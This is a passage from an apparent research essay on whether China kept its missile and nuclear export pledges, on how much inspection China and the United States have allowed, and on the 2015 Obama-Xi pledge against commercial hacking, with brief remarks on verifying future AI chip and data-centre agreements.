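The Missile Technology Control Regime, which Western governments set up in 1987, is a set of voluntary export guidelines. Its main category covers any missile that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China was offering Pakistan the M-11, with an advertised payload of 800 kilograms and a range of 290 kilometres. China considered the missile 10 kilometres short of the limit. But a missile flies farther with a lighter load, so the United States held that an M-11 carrying 500 kilograms would exceed the limit.

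In 1990 American intelligence detected a training version of the M-11 and a launcher that China had sold to Pakistan. President Bush announced sanctions on two Chinese companies in May 1991 but did not impose them until late June. In between, an American envoy offered to drop the sanctions if China accepted the guidelines, and China refused.

Secretary of State James Baker tried again that November, on the first public visit to Beijing by a senior American official since Tiananmen. By his account, the Chinese insisted on saying that China "intends to observe" the guidelines rather than "will observe" them. Baker announced that the promise covered the M-11, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that China "may consider observing" the guidelines. After Bush personally asked for something in writing, China sent a classified letter in February 1992, and Bush lifted the sanctions. Years later,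 Baker told Medeiros that the pledge had clearly covered the longer-range M-9 but probably not the M-11.

China kept the clear part of its missile export pledges, cancelling a contract to sell the M-9 to Syria even though Syria had already made a down payment. But in November 1992 it delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan, according to later testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's nonproliferation centre.

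In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on ten Chinese organisations, though only for transferring missile parts. The CIA believed that complete missiles had arrived, but the State Department judged the evidence insufficient. The law prescribes heavier penalties for complete missiles, which gave the administration a reason to be cautious. China denied everything, and was also furious that summer over the *Yinhe*, a Chinese ship that the Americans had wrongly accused of carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. Jiang had personally assured the American ambassador that the ship carried none. The United States never apologised, and Medeiros found that through the episode it lost the trust of Chinese officials who had been willing to believe American intelligence over their own government's investigations.

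The United States agreed in October 1994 to lift the 1993 sanctions in return for a joint statement that settled the dispute over the M-11. In the statement, China promised not to export any ground-to-ground missile "inherently" capable of reaching both thresholds, whatever its advertised range.

China seems to have kept this promise. Medeiros reports that it had stopped exporting complete missiles of this class, and Vann Van Diepen, a State Department official in the Obama years, said the same. But the trade in parts, materials and know-how continued. An annex to the regime's guidelines lists such items, and it is unclear whether China ever accepted it. In a 1996 fact sheet, the State Department said China's commitment included the annex, but in 2000 a Senate committee reported that the department had told Congress it did not.

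In November 2000 China closed much of this gap on paper by pledging not to give any help with nuclear-capable missiles, rather than just not to sell complete ones. It also promised to publish export controls "as soon as possible". At the same time, the Clinton administration determined that Pakistan had received complete M-11s eight years earlier, but it waived the sanctions that this finding required. In early 2001, according to a press report that Kan cites, a Chinese company sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components. That September the new Bush administration sanctioned the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation, and the sanctions also blocked exports of American satellites to China.

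China published its missile export regulations in August 2002, 21 months after promising them and two months before a summit. The control list closely followed that of the Missile Technology Control Regime. China applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members had still not admitted it when Kan wrote in 2015. By then the Obama administration had imposed proliferation sanctions on Chinese entities 18 times since 2009, some for missile technology. A House committee also requested an intelligence report on China's support for one supplier, Karl Lee, because of his repeated transfers to Iran.

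### Five explanations and a sixth

China stood to gain more from the nuclear deal than from its missile pledges. It had no reactor that could compete on world markets, and the American agreement gave it a way to get one. In return for restraint on missiles, the United States mostly offered relief from penalties it had imposed itself and permission to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets, at $15 million to $30 million a launch.

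Limiting missile exports also cost Chinese firms more than limiting nuclear exports. In the 1980s the government cut military orders and told its arms factories to fund themselves. The institute that designed the M-9 began work on it in 1984 purely for export. When the army's trading company sold older, longer-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in the late 1980s, it reportedly earned about $3 billion. The ring magnets brought in almost nothing by comparison.

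But the size of the reward cannot fully explain the difference, because the reactor agreement was on offer from 1985 and China kept helping Pakistan's weapons programme for at least another decade. China gave up the most, on Iran, only when a president was ready to sign the certification. A large reward probably does little to change a government's behaviour unless that government expects to receive it.

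The visibility of the exports does not explain why the nuclear pledges held better. A missile is much bigger than a ring magnet, yet the Americans acted on the magnets within months and took eight years to reach a formal finding on the M-11s. The delay was due as much to what a finding would oblige the president to do as to what satellites could see. Satellite photographs did not guarantee an admission either. In the 1980s an American official showed China's foreign minister pictures of Chinese Silkworm missiles leaving a Chinese port and arriving in Iran, and the minister still denied supplying them.

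The visibility of exports better explains what happened within each case. China stopped selling complete missiles and cancelled its large nuclear projects in Iran, but exports of valves, gauges, metals and missile components continued. Small goods with civilian uses are harder to spot, and a government can more easily deny knowing about them.

Precise wording helped the pledges hold. China's 1996 pledge used the IAEA's existing distinction between safeguarded and unsafeguarded facilities, so the two governments did not have to agree on their own definition. (AI has no international inspectorate whose definitions negotiators could borrow.) The 1997 pledge covered a single country. The M-11 missile dispute came from a gap in the wording, and the United States has recorded no new sales of complete missiles since the 1994 statement closed it. The 2000 missile pledge counts against this explanation,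 because its terms were fairly clear and shipments to Pakistan reportedly continued within months.

**Taiwan.** China sent M-11 missiles to Pakistan about two months after Bush agreed to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and Medeiros thinks it probably did so in retaliation. Chinese officials then began to argue that arms sales to Taiwan were themselves a form of proliferation. Some added that if Washington could read the 1982 communiqué loosely, Beijing could do the same with its missile pledge. Medeiros found this view especially common in China's military, which had close ties to Pakistan's.

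Still, Pakistan appears to have had a contract for the missiles by 1990, so the F-16 sale to Taiwan may have affected only the timing of the deliveries. Anger over Taiwan also did not stop China from making its nuclear pledge in May 1996, two months after it had fired missiles into the sea near the island.

China issued its nuclear export regulations in 1997, five years before its missile export regulations. For much of the time before the missile rules came out, several state companies competed to sell missiles abroad, and some avoided the agencies meant to supervise them. Their bosses were hard to discipline. For example, Deng Xiaoping's son-in-law ran the company that sold missiles to Saudi Arabia.

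But the delay was partly a choice, since the missile regime published its guidelines in 1987 and China could have copied them long before 2002. Weak enforcement helps explain the leaks in both fields since then, a period when state companies behaved better and small private traders took over more of the business. In 2015 Thomas Countryman, then the State Department's senior nonproliferation official, told senators that China lacked both the enforcement capability and "the level of political commitment" to control such exports.

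**Legitimacy.** Medeiros gives the most weight to whether Chinese officials accepted the rules. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, which suits China. The missile regime's founders wrote its rules without China, and those rules restrict exports of the one kind of weapon in which Chinese exporters had an advantage.

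Chinese objections to the regime were often specific. Hua Di, a former missile engineer, called the thresholds "arbitrary and groundless" and complained that nobody restricted strike aircraft, which can deliver the same warheads. Sha Zukang, a leading arms control diplomat, called the missile "a rather innocent sort of weapon" whose danger depended on how people used it. In 1991 President Yang Shangkun answered American criticism with a proverb, "Only magistrates are allowed to set fires", and pointed out that the United States sold far more weapons than China did.

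These complaints are reasonable, especially the one about aircraft, and they help explain why Chinese officials read the missile pledges so narrowly. But China's acceptance of a rule is hard to measure separately from its compliance. China had also rejected the nonproliferation treaty as discriminatory before joining it in 1992. Its view of the treaty changed as its interests did, including its interest in the reactors the United States was offering.

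Of the six factors, legitimacy and reward together best explain why China generally kept its nuclear export pledges better than its missile export pledges. The wording and visibility of each pledge help explain which parts of it China kept.

### Paying once or paying continually

The United States gave sanctions relief in return for a Chinese missile pledge in 1992, 1994 and 2000. Each time, it gave up its leverage when it lifted or waived the sanctions. If the exports resumed, American officials had to gather new evidence, win an argument inside their own government and impose new sanctions before they had anything to trade. Medeiros does credit the 1991 sanctions with helping to produce the first pledge, at a time when Deng wanted to end China's isolation. But by 2002 Medeiros thought sanctions did China very little harm.

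Reactor cooperation was a standing benefit, meaning one that a government keeps supplying as long as the other keeps its promise. The United States could delay or refuse the next licence without proving a violation to the standard that a sanctions law requires. China could see that it would lose future deliveries if it resumed nuclear business with Iran. The 1997 Iran pledge was narrow, and breaking it would have put valuable reactor cooperation at risk. It held better than any of the broader promises.

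Satellite launches offered a similar benefit on the missile side. They also required American licences, and the business went to the same aerospace organisations that made and sold complete missiles. Medeiros notes that these organisations came to find launches more profitable and less risky than most missile sales. That may be part of why exports of complete missiles stopped while exports of parts did not, since small suppliers of parts had no launch business to lose. Falling demand may also have played a role, because the market for Chinese arms shrank in the 1990s, when the Iran-Iraq war was over and cheap Russian weapons were plentiful.

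A standing benefit has weaknesses too. China stretched one nuclear commitment with the Pakistani reactors and still kept American cooperation, partly because American companies depended on the sales. The benefit also shrinks as the country receiving it learns to do without it. Westinghouse had agreed to transfer its reactor technology to China along with the reactors. By 2015 China was about to start building its own larger version, which the contract allowed it to export.

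## Has either country let the other inspect?

The United States could withhold reactor exports if China broke a nuclear pledge, but it relied mostly on its own intelligence to detect a breach. On-site checks are the alternative, and China has allowed more of them than its reputation suggests. American monitors worked at Chinese launch sites in the 1990s, American export officials have visited Chinese companies for more than two decades, and international inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times. Between the two governments, however, only China has granted access, and none of the main bilateral accords gives Chinese officials a right to inspect anything in the United States.

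### Guarding American satellites in China

In 1988, two years after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, American satellite makers were short of rockets, and the Reagan administration agreed to let them use China's. This was risky because China's Long March rockets use the same boosters as its intercontinental missiles, according to Kan's *China* (2003), a Congressional Research Service chronology of the satellite trade. Advice that made the rockets more reliable could also make the missiles more reliable. The two governments therefore signed a technology safeguards agreement in December 1988 and a new version in February 1993.

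The agreements limited Chinese technicians to "form, fit and function" data, meaning what they needed to attach and connect a satellite to a rocket. Americans had to control access to the satellite 24 hours a day, although it stood on a Chinese military base. The Pentagon had to approve the exporter's plan for preventing leaks and could send monitors to technical meetings and the launch. The monitors checked seals and badges, stopped engineers from saying too much, and reported lapses to Washington. Usually only one or two were on site at a time during the five to eight weeks of preparations.

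The American monitors' job was to protect American technology, and they had no general right to examine the rocket. In September 1992, Chinese technicians spent three days working on guidance equipment in a compartment just below a Swedish satellite. When an American monitor tried to watch, the site commander stopped him. According to a Pentagon memo from that October, the Chinese replied that work on their own equipment did not need monitoring, that the monitor was overzealous, and that they could be trusted.

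The United States was responsible for many of the other gaps in monitoring. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 20 launch campaigns in China that the United States licensed between 1989 and February 1999. The Commerce Department licensed seven of them without requiring monitors, a control plan or explicit compliance with the safeguards agreement. Its officials thought that charging companies for monitors would amount to an export fee, which the law forbade, and the Pentagon had no dedicated budget for monitoring. Monitors still attended three of the seven launches, and one launch never took place. The other three, which carried Hughes satellites in 1995 and 1996, had no monitors.

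The head of the Pentagon's monitoring agency later told senators that he knew of no technology transfer from those three launches that had helped China's missiles. This is weak reassurance, since no monitors were present to detect one. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought China had probably taken advantage of the unmonitored launches and meetings.

### The failure reviews

In February 1996 a Long March rocket exploded while carrying a satellite made by the American company Loral. A Pentagon monitor was at the site. The more serious trouble began a few weeks later when, according to the House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, insurers demanded an independent review of China's investigation. The Chinese launch company invited a Loral vice president, Wah Lim, to chair the review, and Lim recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and European firms.

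Lim's committee met in California in late April and in Beijing a week later. Its members interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians with no monitor present, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. They gave China a report before Loral had consulted the State Department, and they had no licence for any of this.

Loral told the government in May 1996. It maintained that Chinese investigators had themselves traced the fault to a defective solder joint, and that the committee had merely agreed with them. Kan reports that a classified 1997 Pentagon study concluded that Loral and Hughes had significantly improved the guidance of China's nuclear missiles, while the CIA's analysis at the time found no "proliferation concerns".

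The evidence against Hughes was stronger in an earlier case. After a launch failure in 1995, its engineers showed Chinese engineers how to correct their models of the forces on a rocket in flight. A single licensing officer at the Commerce Department approved the release of Hughes's findings without consulting the Pentagon or the State Department. The Pentagon later judged that the help could have contributed to China's missiles but had probably not changed the strategic balance. By late 2003, China had reported 28 successful launches in a row since the 1996 failures. American advice may have helped, but China was also learning from its own accidents.

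Neither company went to trial. In January 2002, Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement, of which $6 million was for improving its own export compliance. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003.

The press reported the criminal investigation in April 1998. That October, Congress moved satellite licensing back to the State Department and required the Pentagon to set up a permanent monitoring organisation. These changes strengthened the system just as launches were declining. China launched no commercial satellites between 2000 and late 2003, and from September 2001 American missile sanctions blocked new satellite exports. The monitoring ended because there were no more American satellites to guard, not because China expelled the monitors.

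The worst known leaks happened in meetings, where seals and cameras would not have stopped them. Checks on AI hardware would have the same weakness, because counting chips does not show what engineers have told each other.

### Visits to Chinese companies

End-use visits are closer to what most people mean by inspection. The two governments first arranged them around the 1998 summit, six years before the understanding between their commerce ministries. The American side requests each visit, and China's commerce ministry schedules it and sends an official along, so the visits depend heavily on the ministry's cooperation.

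The visits are part of a worldwide programme run by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the steps. An analyst picks out a risky shipment using licences, shipping records and intelligence. The bureau notifies the company or its government, and the embassy helps to fix a date. An export control officer then goes to the site, asks to see the goods and compares what is there with the terms of the licence. The officer recommends one of three ratings:

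- favourable, if the buyer is using the goods as the licence and American rules allow
- unfavourable, if there are signs of misuse or diversion
- unverified, if the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused entry or had no premises at its stated address.

Officers can also visit before anything ships, to see whether the buyer is genuine, as the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* explains.

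A visit shows only what is at the site that day. A company with notice can hide problems beforehand and move a machine afterwards, although it would be hard to borrow a large machine tool just for the visit.

The audit covers checks related to Russia and Belarus, and the rates for China may be quite different. Of 676 such checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. In about one in seven checks, the United States did not learn whether the goods were safe or had been diverted.

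The auditors also found weaknesses in how the bureau chose shipments to check. Analysts searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked them in spreadsheets. Most of the analysts interviewed did not know about or did not use the bureau's main guidelines for choosing targets. One looked for shipments 12 months old, while another went back up to five years. A high share of favourable ratings is therefore poor evidence that diversion is rare, because the bureau may never have chosen to check the goods most likely to be missing.

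### A deadline for Beijing

Since 2002 the bureau has kept an Unverified List of foreign companies whose checks it could not complete. A listing is not a finding of guilt. The bureau may use it when it lacks the evidence to put a company on the Entity List, its stricter register, according to *Export Restrictions Lifted on 35 Entities* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But a listing makes American suppliers more cautious. They can no longer use exceptions to licensing rules for the listed company, and they need a signed statement from it even for goods that require no licence.

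Chinese companies have often made up most of the additions to the Unverified List. FreightWaves' *Fifty people added to BIS Unverified List* reported that 36 of the 50 names in one 2019 batch were from mainland China. In February 2022 the bureau added 33 more Chinese companies because it could not complete checks on them "for reasons outside the U.S. government's control" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List*). That phrase could cover an evasive company, a pandemic lockdown or a ministry that had not scheduled the visit. American officials complained particularly about the ministry's delays, which could last for years. A company could stay on the list indefinitely while it waited for a check, but the ministry itself lost nothing by delaying.

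On 7 October 2022 the bureau adopted a policy of putting a company on the Unverified List if a foreign government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after the request. If the government still does not cooperate, the bureau can move the company to the Entity List through a further 60-day process (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*). The policy applies even when the company has done nothing wrong (the law firm WSGR's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy*, 2022).

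That same day the bureau put 31 more Chinese organisations on the Unverified List, including Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory, and removed nine whose reliability it had verified. It did not say which of the 31 it had listed because of government inaction, so outsiders could not tell which faced the new deadline, according to an analysis on JD Supra.

Visits then became more frequent. About two dozen more Chinese companies came off the Unverified List in December 2022, and another six did in July 2024 after the bureau verified them, though it also added eight others then (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 13 Entities Added to Unverified List*). The bureau moved YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, but its stated reason was the risk that YMTC would supply other listed companies, such as Huawei.

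The deadline probably explains much of this, because it gave Chinese companies that needed American goods a strong reason to press their own ministry. The reactor licences worked the same way. The nine companies removed on 7 October are not evidence of the deadline's effect, because their checks came before the policy. The end of China's pandemic restrictions may also explain some of the later visits.

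The arrangement looks worse from Beijing. A Chinese company can lose its American suppliers over a delay it did not cause. The US government requests the visit, rates the result and chooses the penalty, and China gets no visits in the United States in return.

The Bureau of Industry and Security still treats obstruction as a reason for stricter listing, both in China and elsewhere. In September 2025 it put an Indian company on the Entity List partly because the company's evasive conduct had prevented checks.

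**AI chips.** Advanced AI chips need a licence for export to China, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in May 2026 (Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026)). American officials could therefore ask to visit the buyer of a licensed shipment, as they would for a machine tool. But there seems to be no public count of AI chips they have inspected in China. Visits are also poorly suited to chips. Smugglers can move chips easily, and a smuggled chip has no licence showing where to look for it. An officer in Shanghai also cannot find chips that a Chinese company is renting in another country. The November 2026 rule on remote access relies heavily on exporters and data centres to investigate their own customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

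### International inspectors in chemical plants

China has been inspected most under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors to factories that could make them. In a November 2025 white paper (*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*), China's State Council Information Office reported 701 on-site inspections by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. It said no other member had received as many. These are China's own figures, but the inspecting organisation could easily contradict a false total. They count visits and don't show what inspectors found.

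Several factors probably explain why China accepts these inspections but has never accepted anything like them from the United States alone. The inspectors work for an international organisation and visit American plants under the same rules. Most of the sites are civilian. The convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out would hurt China, a major chemical exporter.

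Inspections also help China document a grievance against Japan. Japan left large numbers of chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War and, according to the white paper, has missed four deadlines for destroying them. Some of the 193 inspections outside civilian industry were presumably at places that hold these weapons.

The white paper supports investigations of suspected chemical attacks as long as they follow the convention, and it opposes attempts to get around the agreed procedure. In 2023 China also proposed making industrial inspections "more reasonable and more efficient", which may mean it wants fewer of them.

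A third party also helped in a bilateral dispute, the *Yinhe* affair of 1993. Saudi officials searched the Chinese ship with Americans present and found no chemical-weapon ingredients. China had good reason to want the inspection because it had truthfully denied that the ship carried any.

### What inspectors learn by accident

Even a government that means to keep its promises may refuse inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a mathematical model of two states, one that might secretly arm and another that wants to monitor it.

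Suppose a secret weapons programme has a probability *λ* of succeeding in a given period. If it succeeds, the new weapons become known. If it has not succeeded yet, monitoring detects it with probability *τ*. The chance that the cheating comes to light is then

*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*).

With a 10 percent chance of success and a 50 percent chance of detection, that comes to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55 percent. A state caught cheating loses the benefits of the agreement. The stronger the temptation to cheat, the higher *τ* must be for this threat to work. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum *τ* the transparency requirement.

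But inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles also see its fences, its radar and the condition of its other equipment. The more they see, the better the monitoring state would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would gain more by using what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. So *τ* also has a maximum, called the security requirement. If the maximum is below the minimum, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

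In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors could learn only whether the other side was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Fear of cheating alone therefore doesn't explain why arms control is rare. Their main example is Iraq, which obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Iraq feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

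A weaker state often has more to fear from inspection, because it relies more on concealment. If an enemy learns where all of a country's 600 warheads are, it might believe it could destroy them in a first strike. Learning the location of 600 out of several thousand would be much less useful.

Weakness only partly explains why countries resist inspection. Britain was a great power between the world wars, and it still resisted inspections of its forces because it feared they would reveal vulnerabilities. Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off between transparency and security is worst when a government is generally secretive, the military runs the sites, and the banned activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for civilian work.

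### Testing the theory on China

The chemical inspections fit the theory well, because a civilian chemical plant usually holds few military secrets. The satellite launches fit it too. China let American monitors onto a military base to guard American property, but the base's commander refused to let one of them watch work on the rocket's guidance equipment. His caution was reasonable. Kan cites a press report that American intelligence had learned about China's long-range missiles from information about its space rockets.

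The launches also show that the stronger side can fear exposure. The United States had the better technology, yet Congress was alarmed by what China might have learned. China worried about revealing what it had, whereas the American concern was that China would learn how to build the same technology.

Military secrecy does less to explain why China delayed end-use visits, because many of the companies involved were civilian businesses. If military secrets had been the main obstacle, a threat to put companies on a stricter list should not have produced so many visits so quickly. Some companies may have had diverted goods to hide. For the rest, it seems more likely that the ministry disliked the idea of American officials policing Chinese firms, or gave the visits a low priority until further delay could put companies on the stricter list.

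Nuclear weapons are the hardest test, and Chinese attitudes to inspecting them may have changed less than Chinese capabilities. Tong Zhao's *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (2022) surveys mainstream Chinese thinking and practice from public sources. Zhao had argued for more openness in a 2020 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. As China's nuclear forces become more varied and mobile, he wrote, their survival depends less on keeping their exact number secret. He argued that China should therefore be able to reveal more about the size of its arsenal and its future plans, in return for American willingness to address Chinese concerns about missile defence.

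China has not become more open as its arsenal has grown, as would be expected if weakness were the main reason for its secrecy. Its 2025 white paper avoids the question of transparency about nuclear expansion, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*. Missile defence may be part of the reason. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* notes that Chinese analysts have long given it as a main reason for enlarging the arsenal, and an exact count of Chinese missiles would help the United States decide how many interceptors to build. China may also not want to reveal how far its build-up will go. Its political system is secretive whatever the size of its forces, so its record doesn't show how much of its secrecy about weapons comes from military weakness and how much from that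 system.

Inspecting an AI data centre would raise both countries' fears. Many data centres belong to civilian companies, which should make inspection easier, but the same building may hold military work, customers' data and the model itself, which an inspector might be able to copy. Some proposals for checking AI agreements are therefore designed to measure what the chips are doing without letting the inspector see the model.

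## Did the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking work?

In September 2015 President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack companies to help its own firms compete. The agreement did not provide for inspectors, so the evidence on compliance comes from security companies, intelligence agencies and prosecutors, nearly all of them American. Chinese break-ins at Western companies fell steeply around that time, but the fall began more than a year before the promise. By the end of 2018 the United States was accusing China of breaking it. People who write about AI agreements can therefore cite the case as a success or as a failure.

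### Five officers and a leaked list

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report blaming Unit 61398 of the Chinese army for years of theft from companies. Obama raised the subject with Xi that June at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and the two governments set up a working group on hacking. By then Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had begun leaking documents about American hacking. *Redline Drawn*, a 2016 study by FireEye, which had since bought Mandiant, notes that the leaks complicated any leverage Washington had.

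That December, American officials gave their Chinese counterparts an informal paper that mentioned sanctions and indictments if matters did not improve. James Lewis describes it in CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement*. On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial cyber espionage. China suspended the working group in response, according to McConnell, in *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*

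Lewis disagreed with Americans who thought the indictments were a waste of time because the officers would never stand trial. He wrote that the Chinese "hated the indictments" and did not want sanctions on top of them. His main criticism was that Washington had waited too long to follow up.

In April 2015, Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers. That June, the government disclosed that intruders had broken into its personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management. They took data on 22 million people. According to Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, American officials privately blamed China but regarded the theft as ordinary espionage, and the director of national intelligence said he "kind of salutes them". Lewis writes that the theft still left the administration angry and more willing to confront China.

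On 30 August the *Washington Post* reported that the White House was drawing up a list of Chinese companies and individuals to sanction. Pacific Forum (2016) judged that officials had timed the leak to force action before Xi's state visit in September. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, apparently gave a similar warning in Beijing that week.

Xi then sent Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member in charge of domestic security, to Washington for four days. Officials from the ministries of public security, state security, justice and information technology went with him (China Daily (2015)). The talks were "ugly", according to one description in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2015). After an all-night session, an anonymous official spoke of "substantial agreement", and the administration apparently put the sanctions on hold to avoid spoiling Xi's visit (Fortune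 (2015)). Obama kept making public threats for several more days. Lewis reports that the two sides still had no deal two days before the presidents met.

### What the two presidents promised

The two governments published separate lists of results on 25 and 26 September, but the hacking pledge has the same English wording in both. It appears in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) and as item 48 of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). Pacific Forum notes that negotiators had settled this language before the summit, whereas each side wrote its own statement on many other subjects.

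Under the pledge, neither government may "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft" of companies' trade secrets and other intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". An accuser has to show that a theft meets every part of this description:

- "Conduct" covers hacking by a government's own agencies, including its army.
- "Knowingly support" extends the promise to contractors and criminals, but only if officials knew what they were doing.
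- "Cyber-enabled theft" leaves out bribing an engineer for the same blueprint.
- "Intent" makes the purpose of the theft decisive. Stealing an engine design to build a fighter is allowed, and stealing it to help an airliner manufacturer is not.
  
Xi made use of the word "knowingly" at once. At the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of everyone in a country of 1.3 billion. Obama said he completely understood.

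The agreement's largest omission is espionage for national security. The theft of the personnel records would not have broken the agreement. A few days after the summit, the FBI reported that hackers based in China had stolen military information from Navy and Marine Corps contractors, and that intrusion probably did not break it either (The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 3*). The pledge on theft does not cover sabotage, and the agreement sets no penalties. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke 2021) points out that neither president explained where commercial espionage ended and security espionage began.

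The United States wanted this omission. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* follows the scholar Herbert Lin in arguing that Washington was protecting its own agencies' freedom to take foreign military and commercial secrets for security purposes. Documents leaked by Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into the networks of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The 2015 wording permits that, provided the NSA did not mean to help Huawei's American competitors. Beijing could reasonably see the agreement as a ban on the one kind of spying that the United States said it didn't do.

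China also gave up little on paper, because it had always denied stealing trade secrets for its companies. McConnell observed that the pledge restated what both governments already claimed. China's real concession was to accept that commercial hacking is distinct from other hacking. Burke writes that no Chinese leader had recognised this distinction before.

### Requests, meetings and a hotline

The agreement also included promises that were easier to check. Each government would respond promptly to the other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations. In 2013 the FBI had sent China's police ministry eleven such requests, and Lewis reports that the ministry responded to two. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of each side's responses, and officials would use a hotline to deal with problems that arose with requests. The American end of the hotline would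 be at the Department of Homeland Security or the Justice Department.

China refused to hold talks on hacking between the two militaries, and the list of agencies in the ministerial dialogue includes its police and civilian intelligence but not its army. Lewis believed the army was responsible for most Chinese hacking of the United States.

The first meeting took place on schedule in December 2015. Officials agreed on guidelines for requesting help and planned a joint exercise for the spring. China sent senior leaders to the second meeting, in June 2016, even though the American homeland security secretary had pulled out after a mass shooting in Orlando (NDTV).

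The Trump administration moved the subject into a new Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which met in Washington in October 2017. Both governments said there that they would keep carrying out the 2015 commitments. This counts against a suggestion Burke mentions, that Xi may have seen the understanding as a personal one with Obama that lapsed when Trump took office. But the new dialogue did not become a regular event. In July 2018 Chinese officials were telling Lewis that senior Americans wanted to resume talks on cybersecurity.

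The promise spread to other countries faster than the meetings did. Britain and China announced a similar one in October 2015, and in November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, declared that "no country should conduct or support" hacking for commercial theft. The leaders dropped the word "knowingly", which broadens the promise, but also weakened it by replacing "will" with "should". Their declaration set up no procedure for complaints. Burke thinks the G20 would probably not have agreed to it without the American deal with China.

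### FireEye's count

The best public data on what happened next are in FireEye's study, published in June 2016. The company reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. From its break-in investigations, monitoring service and product data, it counted 262 network compromises, which it defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were on the networks of American organisations, and the other 80 affected 25 other countries.

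FireEye saw more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The monthly figures probably include every intrusion still in progress, since 70 new ones a month would soon have exceeded FireEye's total of 262. FireEye had tracked 60 or 70 hacking groups in 2013, but between September 2015 and June 2016 it saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. The company had made its name by exposing Chinese hackers and sold protection against them, so it had no obvious commercial reason to report a decline.

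FireEye's total includes intrusions for any purpose, against governments as well as companies, so it does not measure breaches of the agreement. If the army had stopped spying on foreign ministries but kept stealing from manufacturers, the count would still have fallen.

FireEye could also see only some of the world's intrusions. It had 3,100 customers in 67 countries in mid-2015 (Weedon (2015), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*), and it acknowledged that its coverage varied by region with its customer base. Hackers who moved on to companies that were not customers would mostly have disappeared from the data. Victims can also take months or years to notice an intruder, so the count for the last few months in any such study is too low. That delay would not explain a decline that began two years before FireEye published.

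Other early evidence was mixed. CrowdStrike, another security company, detected at least seven Chinese attacks on American technology and pharmaceutical companies, beginning the day after the agreement. Late in 2015 the head of American counterintelligence said he had "no indication" from the private sector that anything had changed. But a few months was hardly enough time for Xi's promise to reach every hacker. By June 2016, American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be abiding by its pledge (Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016)). The administration said only that it was still assessing the matter.

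The main reason to doubt that the agreement caused the decline in hacking is that the decline began earlier, in mid-2014 according to FireEye. Because hacking was already falling, a comparison of the year before the September 2015 agreement with the year after would show less hacking even if the agreement had done nothing. Crediting the agreement would require evidence that hacking fell faster, or stayed low for longer, than it would have otherwise.

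Governments sometimes begin to comply while they are still negotiating. That could explain a further drop FireEye saw just before Xi's visit, which the company thought China might have arranged to avoid bad publicity. It can't explain the earlier drop in the summer of 2014, because China had just walked out of the working group.

### From an intrusion to a breach

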